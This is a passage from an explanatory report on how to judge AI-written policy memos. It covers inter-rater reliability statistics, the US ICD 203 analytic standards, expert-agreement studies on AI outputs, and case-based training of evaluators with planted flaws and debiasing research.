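In the mixed batch, 14 of the 20 answers are yes. If you draw two answers at random, the chance of getting one yes and one no is $2 \times 14 \times 6 / (20 \times 19) = 0.44$, so the evaluators disagreed less than half as often as shuffled answers would have. In the other batch, 18 of the 20 answers are yes, and the same calculation gives 0.19. The evaluators disagreed slightly more often than that, 20% of the time, so alpha is negative even though they agreed 80% of the time. Alpha also works with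 more than two evaluators, with missing answers, and with scales on which 2 against 5 is a worse disagreement than 4 against 5.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the memos:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{memos}}}{V_{\text{memos}} + V_{\text{evaluators}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

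Here $V_{\text{evaluators}}$ is the variance from some evaluators scoring more generously than others overall, and $V_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variance. If one evaluator gives three memos 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the variances are 1 for the memos, 0.5 for the evaluators and 0 for error, so the ICC is $1/1.5 = 0.67$. Both evaluators rank the memos in the same order, and if only the order matters, one can leave out $V_{\text{evaluators}}$ and get an ICC of 1. But if the council will consider any memo that scores at least 3.5, the generous evaluator passes two memos and the strict one passes only one.

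Both statistics depend on how much the memos vary in quality. If all the memos are about equally good, $V_{\text{memos}}$ is close to zero and so is the ICC, however carefully the evaluators worked. A low figure therefore means that the scores don't distinguish these memos from one another, which is not always the evaluators' fault.

### The US intelligence standards

The United States rewrote its rules for intelligence analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues these rules as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had only technical amendments since. It requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft"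 standards, and every agency must run a programme that evaluates its reports against them.

The tradecraft standards cover much of what an evaluator would want from the congestion memo. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate information from their own assumptions, consider alternatives, and say whether their view has changed since the last report. They must also express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. "Traffic will fall by 15%" would fail this requirement, while "traffic will very likely fall by at least 10% in the first year" would meet it, whether or not the forecast was true. Analysts may not state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the evidence in the same sentence, because the two are different judgments.

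ICD 203 does not cover the memo's recommendation, because American intelligence analysts are not supposed to advocate policies. A city could use ICD 203 to judge the memo's facts and forecasts, but would need something like the New Zealand framework for the rest.

National Intelligence University (2024) reports that supporters of the standards and many of their critics agree that the standards are necessary but not sufficient for good analysis, and that they have improved the weakest reports more than the best ones. But Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, could find no systematic test of whether two evaluators applying the standards would reach the same score.

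They ran one with 15 people who had marked essays before and held or were studying for postgraduate research degrees, mostly in the humanities. Each person scored 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems, using eight of the nine standards and ODNI's rubric. Before that, they spent two hours in a standardisation session, where they scored the same sample reports and settled their differences over what the criteria meant. Even so, the ICC for a single evaluator was 0.37, which is poor by a common convention. It was 0.61 for the average of three evaluators and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

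When the researchers dropped the criterion on charts and other visual material, the ICC for three evaluators rose from 0.61 to 0.76, about the same as using six evaluators with the full rubric. The criterion on making accurate judgements also fitted badly with the others, and the scores would have been more consistent without it. But deleting criteria to improve agreement is risky, because a criterion can fit badly either when evaluators misunderstand it or when it measures something that the others miss.

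In a discussion afterwards, the evaluators complained of box-ticking. One said that the rubric rewarded "just putting headings and separating information". Another recalled a report that scored very highly without answering the question. Several said they didn't know how much each criterion should count, so they may have applied their own weights. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, asks whether anyone should calculate an overall score from ODNI's scale.

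The reports were short and self-contained, and none of the evaluators was an intelligence officer. Officers might apply the rubric more consistently, but real reports are harder to judge. Marcoci and colleagues did not test whether high-scoring reports were more often right.

### How many evaluators to use

Suppose one evaluator's scores have a reliability of 0.30, a little below what Marcoci and colleagues found. Then 30% of the variance in the scores comes from the memos and 70% from everything else. Averaging the scores of five independent evaluators leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by five:

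$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.70/5} = \frac{0.30}{0.44} \approx 0.68$$

The general version is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which $r_1$ is the reliability of one evaluator and $r_k$ that of the average of $k$ evaluators:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Three evaluators would reach 0.56 and ten would reach 0.81, which is only 0.13 more than five would reach. The city has to decide whether that gain is worth five more people's time, and it could be for a memo that will commit the city to years of charges.

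The formula assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent, so they must score before they talk. If the most senior person speaks first and the others move towards her score, the city gets something closer to one independent opinion than five. An agency in New Zealand could calculate its panel's reliability from the preliminary scores that members write down before they meet, but not from the agreed score.

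The formula also treats everything the evaluators have in common as if it were quality. Suppose all the evaluators like a polished layout, which has nothing to do with the soundness of the reasoning, and the variance of each person's scores is 0.15 from the reasoning, 0.15 from the layout and 0.70 from individual error. The reliability is still 0.30 for one evaluator and 0.68 for five, but the reasoning accounts for only $0.15/0.44$, or 34%, of the variance in the five-person average. With a thousand evaluators, the reliability would be almost 1 and the reasoning's share would be about 50%, but adding more evaluators could not raise that share above 50%.

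### Choosing the evaluators

A city should therefore look for people who don't all make the same mistakes and who can judge the matter at hand. Reputation is a weak guide to whether they can. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, argues in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* that a good research record is weak evidence of good judgement about the larger questions raised by advanced AI. He thinks that research and strategy need different skills, and that people who confuse the two defer too much to researchers.

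He offers an argument rather than a measurement, but it agrees with the research that Marcoci and colleagues cite, which found that the reliability of experts' judgements had little or no connection with their qualifications, years of experience, publications or standing among their peers. The argument also applies well beyond AI. For example, an engineer's publications on traffic flow don't show that she can judge whether the city should use its political capital on a congestion charge rather than on housing.

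It is better to test candidates, for example by asking them to mark a few old memos with known errors. The city could also follow New Zealand's practice of mixing insiders with outsiders and excluding anyone who helped write the paper. For the congestion charge, a sensible panel might include a bus planner, someone who has run a charge in another city, and someone who knows the shops in the centre, since they would probably make different mistakes.

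A trial like this tests only the parts of the job that have known answers. To find people with good strategic judgement, the city needs someone who can already recognise it, and that person's ability is just as hard to establish. Written records of a candidate's past forecasts help, but most people don't have any. The city can at least avoid treating seniority as proof of good judgement, and count each evaluator's scores only on the criteria they have shown some ability to judge.

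### Two tests of experts on AI output

Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems, has published one of the more elaborate methods for setting criteria. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's staff spent several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners in different fields, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. Besides asking for general principles, the staff showed these experts specific AI answers and asked what they noticed, what they compared each answer with, and what would have changed their minds.

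The experts differed in emphasis but tended to follow similar steps. They worked out what kind of response the question needed, looked at how the AI system had handled any assumptions in the question, checked for the marks of quality in their field, and then judged the answer as a whole. A small group at the company turned these steps into written rules, called editorial standards, and revised them against examples. Other experts then used the standards to label AI answers. Where they kept disagreeing, the company took this as a sign that a rule was unclear and rewrote the rule. The company uses the finished labels to set up AI judges, which are models that rate answers in place of people.

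The company tested the standards on AI answers about the news. Two experts who had not helped write the standards separately applied them to material set aside for the test. The company required an alpha of at least 0.67.

| What the experts decided | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which of six types a cited source belongs to | 0.83 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 |
| Whether the answer is approximately neutral | 0.72 |
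| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 |

These are good results for questions on which people often disagree, especially neutrality. But whether a source is a scholarly journal or a think tank is nearly a matter of fact, and the neutrality verdict came from a flowchart that ended in yes or no. The experts were not asked whether a strategy was wise, and the company has left the accuracy of the answers for later work. It also added extra examples of rare categories to its tests, which makes the estimate more precise but can raise alpha above what the same experts would reach on typical material.

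Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". The same objection applies to their paper, in which people from Forum AI test Forum AI's own method. They acknowledge that another panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different standards.

Experts agreed far less when they had to judge complex work as a whole. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to plan a study that would use public genetic data to predict which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Such a plan is more like strategic advice than a citation is, because the planner has to choose data, methods and tests and defend the combination. Two experts, who did not know which system had produced each output, rated 21 outputs for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and the intraclass correlation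 (ICC) for a single rating was −0.15.

The experts' scores differed by an average of 0.67 points, which is not much on a seven-point scale, so the negative figure doesn't mean that they held opposite views. But the outputs differed from one another even less, so the scores contained almost no shared information about which were better. The study compared AI systems with and without a package of added research instructions. Those with the package scored 0.39 points higher, which is less than the typical gap between the two experts, so the researchers, who work for the company that makes the package, treat the result as a reason for a larger study.

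The 0.83 and −0.15 came from studies that differed in design as well as field, so the figures don't establish that news experts agree and medical experts don't. Forum AI asked narrow questions, rewrote its rules until people could apply them the same way, and used about 150 varied items. The medical experts also had a rubric, with more than a dozen items, but they judged only 21 very similar outputs. The comparison suggests that two evaluators can probably learn to agree on whether the congestion memo considers alternatives. They may still give unrelated answers when the council asks them which of five competent memos is best.

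### Errors and differences of values

Evaluators can disagree without any of them making an error. For example, three evaluators who rate the charge on how much it would reduce traffic and how well it would protect low-paid drivers may reach different overall ratings because each decides how much the two criteria should count.

| Evaluator | Traffic | Protection | Weights | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
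| A | 5 | 2 | 80% and 20% | 4.4 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 30% and 70% | 2.9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 80% and 20% | 2.0 |

A and B expect the same outcomes but disagree about how much those outcomes matter. A traffic study wouldn't settle that disagreement, and their average of 3.65 represents neither view. A and C care about the same things but expect different amounts of traffic, so evidence from other cities could help them agree. If the council saw only the overall scores, it would probably think that B and C agreed.

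The evaluators should therefore write down their weights before they see the memo, and score each criterion separately. The city can then recalculate each evaluator's total using the others' weights. If A's and B's totals match once they use the same weights, they differed in their values. To find out how much of the disagreement is inconsistency, the city can have the same person score the same memo again a month later.

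Evaluators' values and forecasts can't be fully separated. People who dislike a charge on principle may also persuade themselves that it won't reduce traffic, and so give it a low traffic score. It helps to have evaluators write down what traffic count would change their minds, because someone who can't name one is probably not making a forecast.

Once the city knows why its evaluators disagree, it can reduce errors with more evaluators or better evidence, but it should take differences of values to the council, noting who would favour the charge under which weights. Forum AI calls the deepest disagreements "reasonable pluralism", refers them to a larger group, and takes a majority vote if that group can't agree. A company that needs one label for each answer has to settle disagreements in some such way, although Goldfarb and colleagues concede that a single label can hide important ambiguity.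 An elected council that accepted such a vote would be handing its own job to the evaluators.

### Agreement on polish

When evaluators agree, they may be agreeing about how well the memo reads. New Zealand's scale mentions polish in its top two levels, and the evaluators in Marcoci and colleagues' study thought that clear headings had earned marks for weak content. When people wrote all the memos, polish was a reasonable clue to quality, since a paper full of typing errors had probably been prepared carelessly in other ways too, though the New Zealand panel did find papers with thorough analysis obscured by bad writing. Polish is a much weaker clue with AI systems, because they produce tidy prose whether or not their analysis is thorough.

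In the medical study, for example, non-expert reviewers rated Kimi K2.6's outputs 1.68 points higher with the added instructions, while experts saw no difference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have made the work more readable and better organised without removing the problems that experts noticed. The comparison rests on only three outputs. In *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, Yang and Zhu (2026) similarly argue, from two cases in their own work, that outputs can score well and still lack the reasoning the policy task requires.

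Scoring presentation separately helps a little, because evaluators can then credit good prose there instead of in the score for analysis. A better check is to change the content while keeping the writing equally polished. The city could give some evaluators the memo with revenue of $60 million and others the same memo with the correct figure of $51 million. If evaluators within each group agree closely and both groups give the analysis a 4, their agreement does not depend on whether the revenue figure is right.

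## Teaching evaluators with cases

An evaluator who gives the analysis a 4 whether the memo's revenue forecast is $60 million or $51 million has probably judged the writing without checking the arithmetic. An instructor could tell evaluators to check revenue forecasts, but the next memo will have a different fault. Business and policy schools have a similar problem, because they prepare people for decisions that nobody can list in advance. Many of them use case-based teaching, in which students analyse and discuss specific decisions, real or invented.

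### How schools use cases

Harvard Business School has taught mainly with cases for about a century, and schools of public policy use them too. A typical case is ten or twenty pages long. It describes an organisation and its problem, includes some tables of figures, and ends at the point where somebody has to decide. Students read it before class, where the instructor asks one of them what they would do, invites others to object, and writes the main arguments on the board. The class may vote at the end, and the instructor may then hand out a sequel describing what the organisation did.

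The case method suits questions without an answer key because an instructor can criticise a student's reasoning without claiming to know the right decision. It also gives students far more practice than a career would, since they can work through several hundred decisions in two years. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include feedback on whether a judgement was right. In a case discussion, feedback comes from the instructor and the other students, so a student who argues fluently for a bad plan can leave believing it was good.

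### Judging someone else's recommendation

Students working through an ordinary case decide what they would do, but evaluators have to decide whether someone else's proposal is sound, which changes the exercise in several ways.

Students normally take the figures in a case as true because the case writer vouches for them. In an AI memo, however, wrong figures may be the main fault. A case for evaluators therefore has to include the sources the memo cites, or at least enough of them for a careful reader to discover that one does not support the claim it is cited for.

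The memo also frames the question in advance. A student who reads about a congested city can suggest higher parking fees, bus lanes or a congestion charge, but an evaluator who reads six pages comparing a charge with doing nothing may never think of parking fees. Trainees need practice at listing the options before they open the memo.

Evaluators also have to judge a memo's quality separately from whether they agree with it. A student can argue for the plan she prefers, but an evaluator must be able to give a high score to a memo that recommends a plan she opposes. An instructor can train this by asking each trainee which option they favour and then giving them a well-argued memo for another one.

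### Carrying over structure

Cases are useful only if people can apply them to situations that look different. Suppose a trainee has learned to find the $9 million error in the memo on the $6 charge. The next memo comes from a streaming service with 500,000 subscribers, which plans to raise its monthly price from $10 to $12. It expects 8% of subscribers to cancel and forecasts revenue of $6 million a month. That figure counts all 500,000 subscribers at the new price, but if 40,000 leave, revenue is $5.52 million.

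This memo has the same structure as the city's, though it contains no cars, buses or mayor. In both, a higher price drives some people away, and the forecast counts their money anyway. A trainee who has learned this structure, and not just the surface details, will check the revenue wherever a price changes how many people pay, not only in memos about traffic.

Comparing two cases seems to help people find the structure the cases share. Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, describe an experiment with four-year-olds. Some saw a baseball cap and a fedora, both labelled "blicket", and others saw only one hat. The children who had seen two hats were more willing to call a sombrero a blicket than to call an igloo one, although the igloo had a similar shape and colour. Children who had seen one hat were unsure what the word meant. With two examples, a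 learner can match up their parts and notice shared features, such as that people wear both on their heads.

The same idea has worked with adults learning to negotiate. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003) asked some teams to compare two training cases and identify the negotiation principle in them. Other teams analysed the same cases one at a time. All the teams then negotiated face to face in a new situation where the principle would help. Teams that had compared the cases were more likely to use it, while those that had analysed them separately did no better than teams with no training. Teams and individuals transferred what they had learned at similar rates.

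This result raises doubts about ordinary case teaching, which usually covers one case per class. The researchers asked the successful teams to look for a principle as well as to compare, so comparison may not explain the whole effect. But in a later paper, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing examples the best-established way to help people apply a structure to new problems. Other methods, such as having learners explain an example to themselves, had given inconsistent results.

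Alfieri and colleagues combined 57 experiments on the subject, which contained 336 separate tests. Case comparison beat the alternatives, which included studying the same cases one after another and traditional lessons, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations (95% interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person who compared cases did better than about 69% of the people who learned in another way. The size of the advantage depended on how the teaching worked:

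| Feature of the experiment | Advantage of comparing cases, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Learners looked for similarities | 0.68 |
| Learners looked for similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| Learners looked only for differences | −0.19 |
| Instructor stated the principle before the comparison | 0.37 |
| Instructor stated the principle afterwards | 1.18 |
| Instructor never stated the principle | 0.47 |
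| Test came immediately | 0.57 |
| Test came later the same day | 0.44 |
| Test came on a later day | 0.22 |

These figures suggest that an instructor should ask trainees what the city's memo and the streaming service's memo have in common, and let them struggle with the question before explaining the error. Much of the benefit seems to disappear by the next day, which matters to a city whose next memo may arrive in six months.

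The experiments compared in the table also differed in other ways. The patterns held up when Alfieri and colleagues checked whether related features could explain them, but some of the figures rest on few tests. Only seven tests asked for differences alone, and about 29 gave the principle afterwards. Many of the experiments taught mathematics, science or the meanings of words, sometimes to children. Learners' ages and prior experience did not reliably change the size of the benefit, which is some reason to expect it in adult evaluators, but finding a fault in a policy memo is a very different task from solving an equation.

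### Research on the case method

Reviews of the case method are favourable, but the evidence is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. *A meta-analysis of the influence of case method and lecture teaching* (2024) combined 22 investigations and found that cases improved knowledge and skills more than lectures did. Cases had no significant effect on motivation or attitudes, which is surprising because teachers often praise the method for engaging students. *Exploration of the efficacy of the case method of teaching*, which reviews studies from various university courses, notes their small samples and inconsistent measures.

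*Case-based learning for professional practice*, a summary of recent research by Australian Catholic University, reports reasonable confidence that cases help students learn, but less confidence about how much they help or which design is best. According to the summary, much of the research comes from medicine, nursing and pharmacy. Those fields are easier to teach than strategy in one important respect, because the instructor can often check a student's diagnosis against a laboratory test or the patient's recovery.

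Knowing more doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will judge better. In *Case-method teaching*, Radi Afsouran, Charkhabi and colleagues (2018) list better decisions, the benefit that matters most to evaluators, among the benefits of using cases in workplace training. But they also say that there has not been enough empirical research, which leaves this benefit with the least support.

None of these experiments and reviews tested case teaching on people who evaluate advice from AI systems. The evidence comes from students who learned to negotiate, solve problems or treat patients, so applying it to evaluators is an extrapolation.

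### The Carter Racing experiment

Cases can also test judgement that people have learned in other ways. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) used one in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* to find out whether training against confirmation bias works when nobody reminds people of it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for it.

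The training was a video game in which players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out the bias. After each level, the game explains the bias, shows players how strongly they displayed it, and gives them practice problems with immediate feedback. Students at the business school HEC Paris played for 80 to 100 minutes.

The test was a modified version of Carter Racing, a well-known business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw at a large cost. The story and the potential winnings favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which the team's engines have failed, but seems inconclusive by itself. Another shows the temperatures at which engines survived. The graphs have different scales, but a student who compares them can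 see that the engine will almost certainly fail at today's temperature.

An evaluator needs the same habit. If the congestion memo lists cities where a charge reduced traffic, the evaluator has to ask about cities where it didn't.

Students met the case in a regular class, with different teaching staff and no mention of the game. Some had already played it and some had signed up for a later session. Sellier and colleagues excluded 26 students who weren't certain that the case was new to them, which left 290. Of the 182 who had played, 58.8% decided to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. That is a difference of 13.4 percentage points, or about one better decision for every seven or eight people trained. (The 2019 article calls this "29% less likely", while the current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* says 19%, which is what the two percentages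 give.)

Most of the trained students still made the wrong decision. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 25 percentage points. Students chose their own training sessions, so better decision makers may have signed up for earlier ones. Trained students scored slightly higher on a test of whether people think past an intuitive answer, though the training may have caused that. The difference in decisions persisted when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score and for university grades. It was also present among the 50 students who played within a day of the case. In that group, 50.0% of the trained students and 85.7% of the others chose to race. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

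The students' written reasons make it less clear what they learned. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They were also no more likely to mention temperature or use it in their argument, although temperature was the reason to withdraw. The training may have made them less eager to race without helping them find the temperature pattern in the graphs.

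Sellier and colleagues considered whether the game had just made people more cautious. Trained students were less confident, but their confidence did not explain their decisions. A matching case in which racing was the right choice would have been a more convincing check. Without one, training that taught students always to withdraw would also have appeared to work.

There is little other evidence that such training carries over to real decisions. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found 12 studies that measured its effects after at least two weeks. Most found that games still reduced bias on later tests, but only one, presumably that of Sellier and colleagues, tested whether the effect transferred to a realistic task outside the training. The review concludes that there is not enough evidence that these methods substantially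 improve real-life decisions. It also reports that teaching people about biases in the abstract does little to reduce them, so a lecture on confirmation bias would probably not improve the city's panel.

### Building a casebook

A city that wants to train evaluators needs a collection of cases in which good and bad advice are not always easy to tell apart. It could include five kinds:

| Kind of case | Example | What trainees practise |
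|---|---|---|
| Real decision with the outcome withheld | A city's papers on a proposed tram line, up to the day of the vote | Judging from the evidence available at the time |
| Good decision that ended badly | A city tests a charge for a year on sound data, and a rail strike fills the roads | Not blaming advice for bad luck |
| Bad decision that ended well | A city introduces a charge without checking that it has the legal power, and nobody sues | Not crediting advice for good luck |
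| Pair that differs in one respect | Two copies of a memo, only one of which considers parking fees | Noticing the content behind identical prose |
| AI memo with planted flaws | The $6 memo with its $60 million forecast | Finding errors in fluent writing |

Cases about real decisions are safest when built from the original documents. A case writer who knows how a tram line turned out will tend to include the engineer's warning that proved right and leave out forty others that proved wrong. It helps if somebody who doesn't know the outcome selects the documents. The writer should then disguise the case, as Sellier and colleagues did when they renamed Carter Racing, because a trainee who recognises a decision usually knows how it ended.

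The casebook also needs good decisions that ended well and bad ones that ended badly. If luck reversed the result in every case, trainees would soon learn to call any failure a good decision. When all four combinations of decision and outcome appear in similar numbers, trainees can't use the outcome to guess whether the decision was good. The best way to determine which decisions were good is to have a panel judge them without seeing the results. If the panel splits, the case can be useful for discussion, but it shouldn't count towards trainees' marks.

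Pairs need to be chosen carefully, because learners who looked only for differences in Alfieri and colleagues' data did slightly worse than those who learned in other ways. Near-identical memos are useful for testing, since the instructor can give one version to each half of the class and see whether the scores differ. Memos that look different but share a fault, like those of the city and the streaming service, are probably better for teaching. Alfieri and colleagues also warn that very detailed cases can lead learners to match irrelevant features, so the early pairs should be short. Later ones can be as long and untidy as real memos.

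A planted flaw is an error added to a piece of advice to test whether evaluators find it. It provides ground truth, which most of a strategic memo lacks. An author can change a forecast, remove the only paragraph about low-paid drivers, or cite a study that found the opposite of what the memo claims. The author then lists each change and explains how it affects the recommendation. Some memos should have no planted flaws, or trainees will learn to always expect one and will mark down good work to be safe.

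Planted flaws may be unrealistic because people may choose errors that are easy to describe, while an AI system may make subtler ones, such as basing a forecast on an unstated assumption about fuel prices. The city should add real errors from AI memos as its evaluators discover them. It should also expect trainees to find faults missing from the list, and update the list when they do.

### A lesson on the $6 memo

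In a 90-minute lesson, six trainees each get the memo and its main sources. Before opening the memo, they spend five minutes listing a congested city's options and the people a charge would affect. They then read alone for half an hour, write their reasons, and score the memo's analysis out of 5. Nobody speaks until the instructor has collected the papers.

Suppose six trainees score the memo 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The trainee who gave a 2 noticed that the forecast includes money from drivers who will have stopped coming. One trainee who gave a 3 objects that the memo leaves out parking fees, and the other writes only that it "could go deeper". The instructor asks this last trainee which claim needed more depth, because a criticism that would fit any memo doesn't help the council.

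The discussion takes about 25 minutes. The instructor doesn't reveal their own score and asks trainees to read out their reasons before their scores, starting with those who disagree most. Everyone has to point to a sentence in the memo or to something missing from it. If a trainee says the charge is unfair to night-shift nurses, the instructor asks whether the memo got a fact wrong, left the nurses out, or gave their interests a different weight than the trainee would. Only the last is a difference of values, and it shouldn't reduce the score for analysis.

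The instructor then hands out the list of planted flaws, which contains the $9 million error and the missing alternatives, and a sealed card with an invented account of what happened next. In half of the accounts, traffic fell by 16% and the mayor won re-election. In the others, the council abandoned the charge after eight months.

The trainees score the memo again and say what changed their minds. Most will probably lower their scores because of the flaws, but the cards should make almost no difference, since everyone has read the same memo and knows its flaws. If people whose card reports a good outcome give higher scores, the class has shown outcome bias, and seeing it in their own scores may persuade trainees more than reading about students in 1988. With six trainees, a difference could easily be due to chance. In a class of 40, with 20 people for each card, a true gap of 0.9 standard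 deviations would reach statistical significance about 80% of the time.

The second scores can differ. One trainee may settle on a 3 because the council can correct the revenue figure in a minute, while another stays at 2 because no one can supply the missing comparison before the vote. The instructor should ask both to write down their reasoning but not press them to agree.

In the last part of the lesson, the trainees read a one-page version of the streaming memo and say what the two memos have in common. The instructor then states the principle that when a policy changes behaviour, every later calculation should use the changed behaviour. The second score can't show whether the trainees have learned this, because they have just seen the answer. A better test is to give them a memo on a plastic-bag tax a few weeks later, with the same kind of error and no hint that it is there.

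### Longo's briefing-note course

Justin Longo, who teaches public administration at the University of Regina in Canada, already has students work on AI-written policy advice. He earlier ran a workshop on using ChatGPT to write briefing notes, which are short documents that summarise an issue for a decision maker and usually recommend what to do. *Navigating the AI Frontier in Policy Education*, by Longo, Boucher and colleagues, describes the workshop.

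According to the University of Regina's *Harnessing GenAI*, Longo's graduate students ask an AI tool of their choice to draft a note. They paste the draft into Word and revise it with tracked changes on, checking and updating its facts, adapting it to the politics of the place concerned, adding and deleting content, and correcting its tone and format. They submit every prompt along with the revised note, and Longo grades them on how much value they added to the AI's version.

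Unlike an ordinary essay, tracked changes to an AI system's raw output show which claims a student deleted and which the student kept. The instructor can check whether the deleted claims were wrong. If a false claim remains, the student either missed it or believed it. Students also see the errors the system really makes.

But editing is different from evaluation. A skilled editor can make a poor recommendation persuasive, and a student may replace a paragraph without being able to say whether the original was sound. Grading the value added also gives students a reason to make changes, and a student who starts with a weak prompt has more room to improve the draft than one whose tool produces an excellent draft. The submitted prompts would help an instructor notice this.

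A course for evaluators could give everyone the same drafts, including some that need few changes, and ask for a score before any editing. Students would then get credit for leaving a sound paragraph alone. The university's course description has no information on whether its students become better at judging AI advice.

### The instructor's taste and hindsight

Evaluators' scores usually move closer together when they train together, but this doesn't prove that the course works, because the trainees may only have learned what the instructor likes. If she dislikes congestion charges or enjoys memos that open with a bold claim, her students can pick that up without her ever saying it, and then agree with one another while sharing her mistakes.

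An instructor can reduce this risk by withholding her own score and letting a colleague from another field run some of the lessons. The colleague's own class can also mark a few of the same memos. If each class agrees internally but the two classes disagree with each other, they have learned different tastes. Planted flaws are another check, particularly in the parts of a memo the instructor doesn't normally care about.

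Hindsight can distort a case even when the outcome is hidden from students. Case writers usually know how the decision turned out, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Carter Racing gives students two graphs that together contain the answer, but someone running a real team would first have to work out which graphs to draw. Trainees may also guess that a decision is in the casebook because it went badly wrong. The remedy is to include routine decisions, such as a city that raised parking fees by 50 cents and got roughly the result it expected.

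### False analogies

People who have studied memorable cases may start to see them everywhere. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May studied how American officials misuse history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they proposed routines to slow decision makers down before they draw conclusions from a comparison with the past.

Officials start by listing what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they presume, according to *A Framework for Foresight* in War on the Rocks. When somebody offers a historical comparison, officials list its similarities to the present and its differences. May looked for at least three of each. NASA has included similar steps in an outline for using history in decisions, along with defining the decision makers' objectives and identifying the courses of action that are feasible now.

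Suppose the congestion memo argues that residents will come to accept the charge because people in another city did. An evaluator might write:

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | About 40,000 vehicles enter each day; traffic fell in the other city after its charge began |
| Unclear | How many low-paid drivers have no bus; whether state law allows a charge |
| Presumed | Residents will accept the charge within a year |
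| Likenesses | Similar population; old, crowded centre; charge of about the same size |
| Differences | The other city bought its buses first; most of its commuters lived near a railway; it held a vote before making the charge permanent |

The claim about residents belongs under "presumed", although the memo presents it as a lesson from experience. The differences also cast doubt on it, because drivers who can take a train are likely to resent a charge less than drivers who must wait 18 months for a bus service.

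The evaluator should ask how each entry would affect the result that the memo predicts, rather than just count the entries. Similarities between two cities are easy to find, and a single difference may matter more than all of them. The two cities' populations probably have little to do with whether residents accept the charge, but whether the buses or the charge comes first could decide it.

This routine is compatible with the advice to look for similarities when comparing cases, because the two serve different purposes. In training, similarities help people discover a principle. When people apply a case to a live decision, they already have a similarity in mind and may overlook a difference.

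Neustadt and May also warned against ignoring the history of the issue itself. In 1979, while the Senate was considering an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, President Carter's administration treated a Soviet brigade in Cuba as a new provocation, although it had been there for years. The treaty lost many of its supporters, and Carter withdrew it after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, the administration could have avoided the episode if any of the main participants had asked when the brigade arrived. For the congestion charge, the equivalent question is whether the city has tried to introduce one before, and what stopped it.

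Analogies can also influence people who didn't choose them. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, an article on comparisons with the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, cites a study in which historical analogies shifted public opinion on a foreign-policy action by about 7 percent. It adds that people who use such analogies have typically made up their minds already. An AI system makes it easier to find an analogy for a position already held, since anyone can ask it for a precedent that supports their side. An evaluator could ask the same system for the best precedent against the recommendation and apply the same lists to both.

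### Cases that AI systems have already read

Well-known cases are a poor test of what an AI system can do, because an LLM's training text may include the case, student essays about it and discussions of its solution. A system that recommends withdrawing from the race in the Carter Racing case may have found the pattern in the graphs, or it may be repeating an answer from its training data. If evaluators practice on advice about cases like this, they may come to trust the system's reasoning on new problems more than it deserves.

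Sellier and colleagues renamed the case and modified it slightly to stop students from finding the solution online. That may no longer be enough, because trainees can also ask an AI system for help, and a current LLM could probably recognise a story about a cold day, a risky engine and two graphs under any name.

An instructor can test whether an AI system already knows a disguised case by giving it the case without the exhibits and asking what happened next. If the system names the original or describes the right answer without the data, the case is compromised. Failing to name the original is weaker evidence that the case is safe, because the system may still use what it has read. New cases from a city's own unpublished files are safer, as long as nobody pastes them into a chatbot whose provider may train on them.

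## Rater training, forecasting practice and tests of whether training worked

Two people who have studied the same cases can find the same faults in a memo and still score it differently, because one deducts half a point for a missing comparison and the other deducts two. Employers have the same problem when managers rate staff, and psychologists have spent decades working out how to train those managers. A city that borrows their methods still has to find out whether its evaluators have become better at catching bad advice.

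### Frame-of-reference training

Training raters by warning them about common errors, such as giving everyone high marks or letting one good quality raise every score, can make their ratings less accurate. *Time To Change the Bathwater* (Gorman, Cunningham and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence in which, according to its title, rater training created "new response sets" and decreased accuracy. The raters had learned to avoid scores that looked like errors, without necessarily learning to recognise good work.

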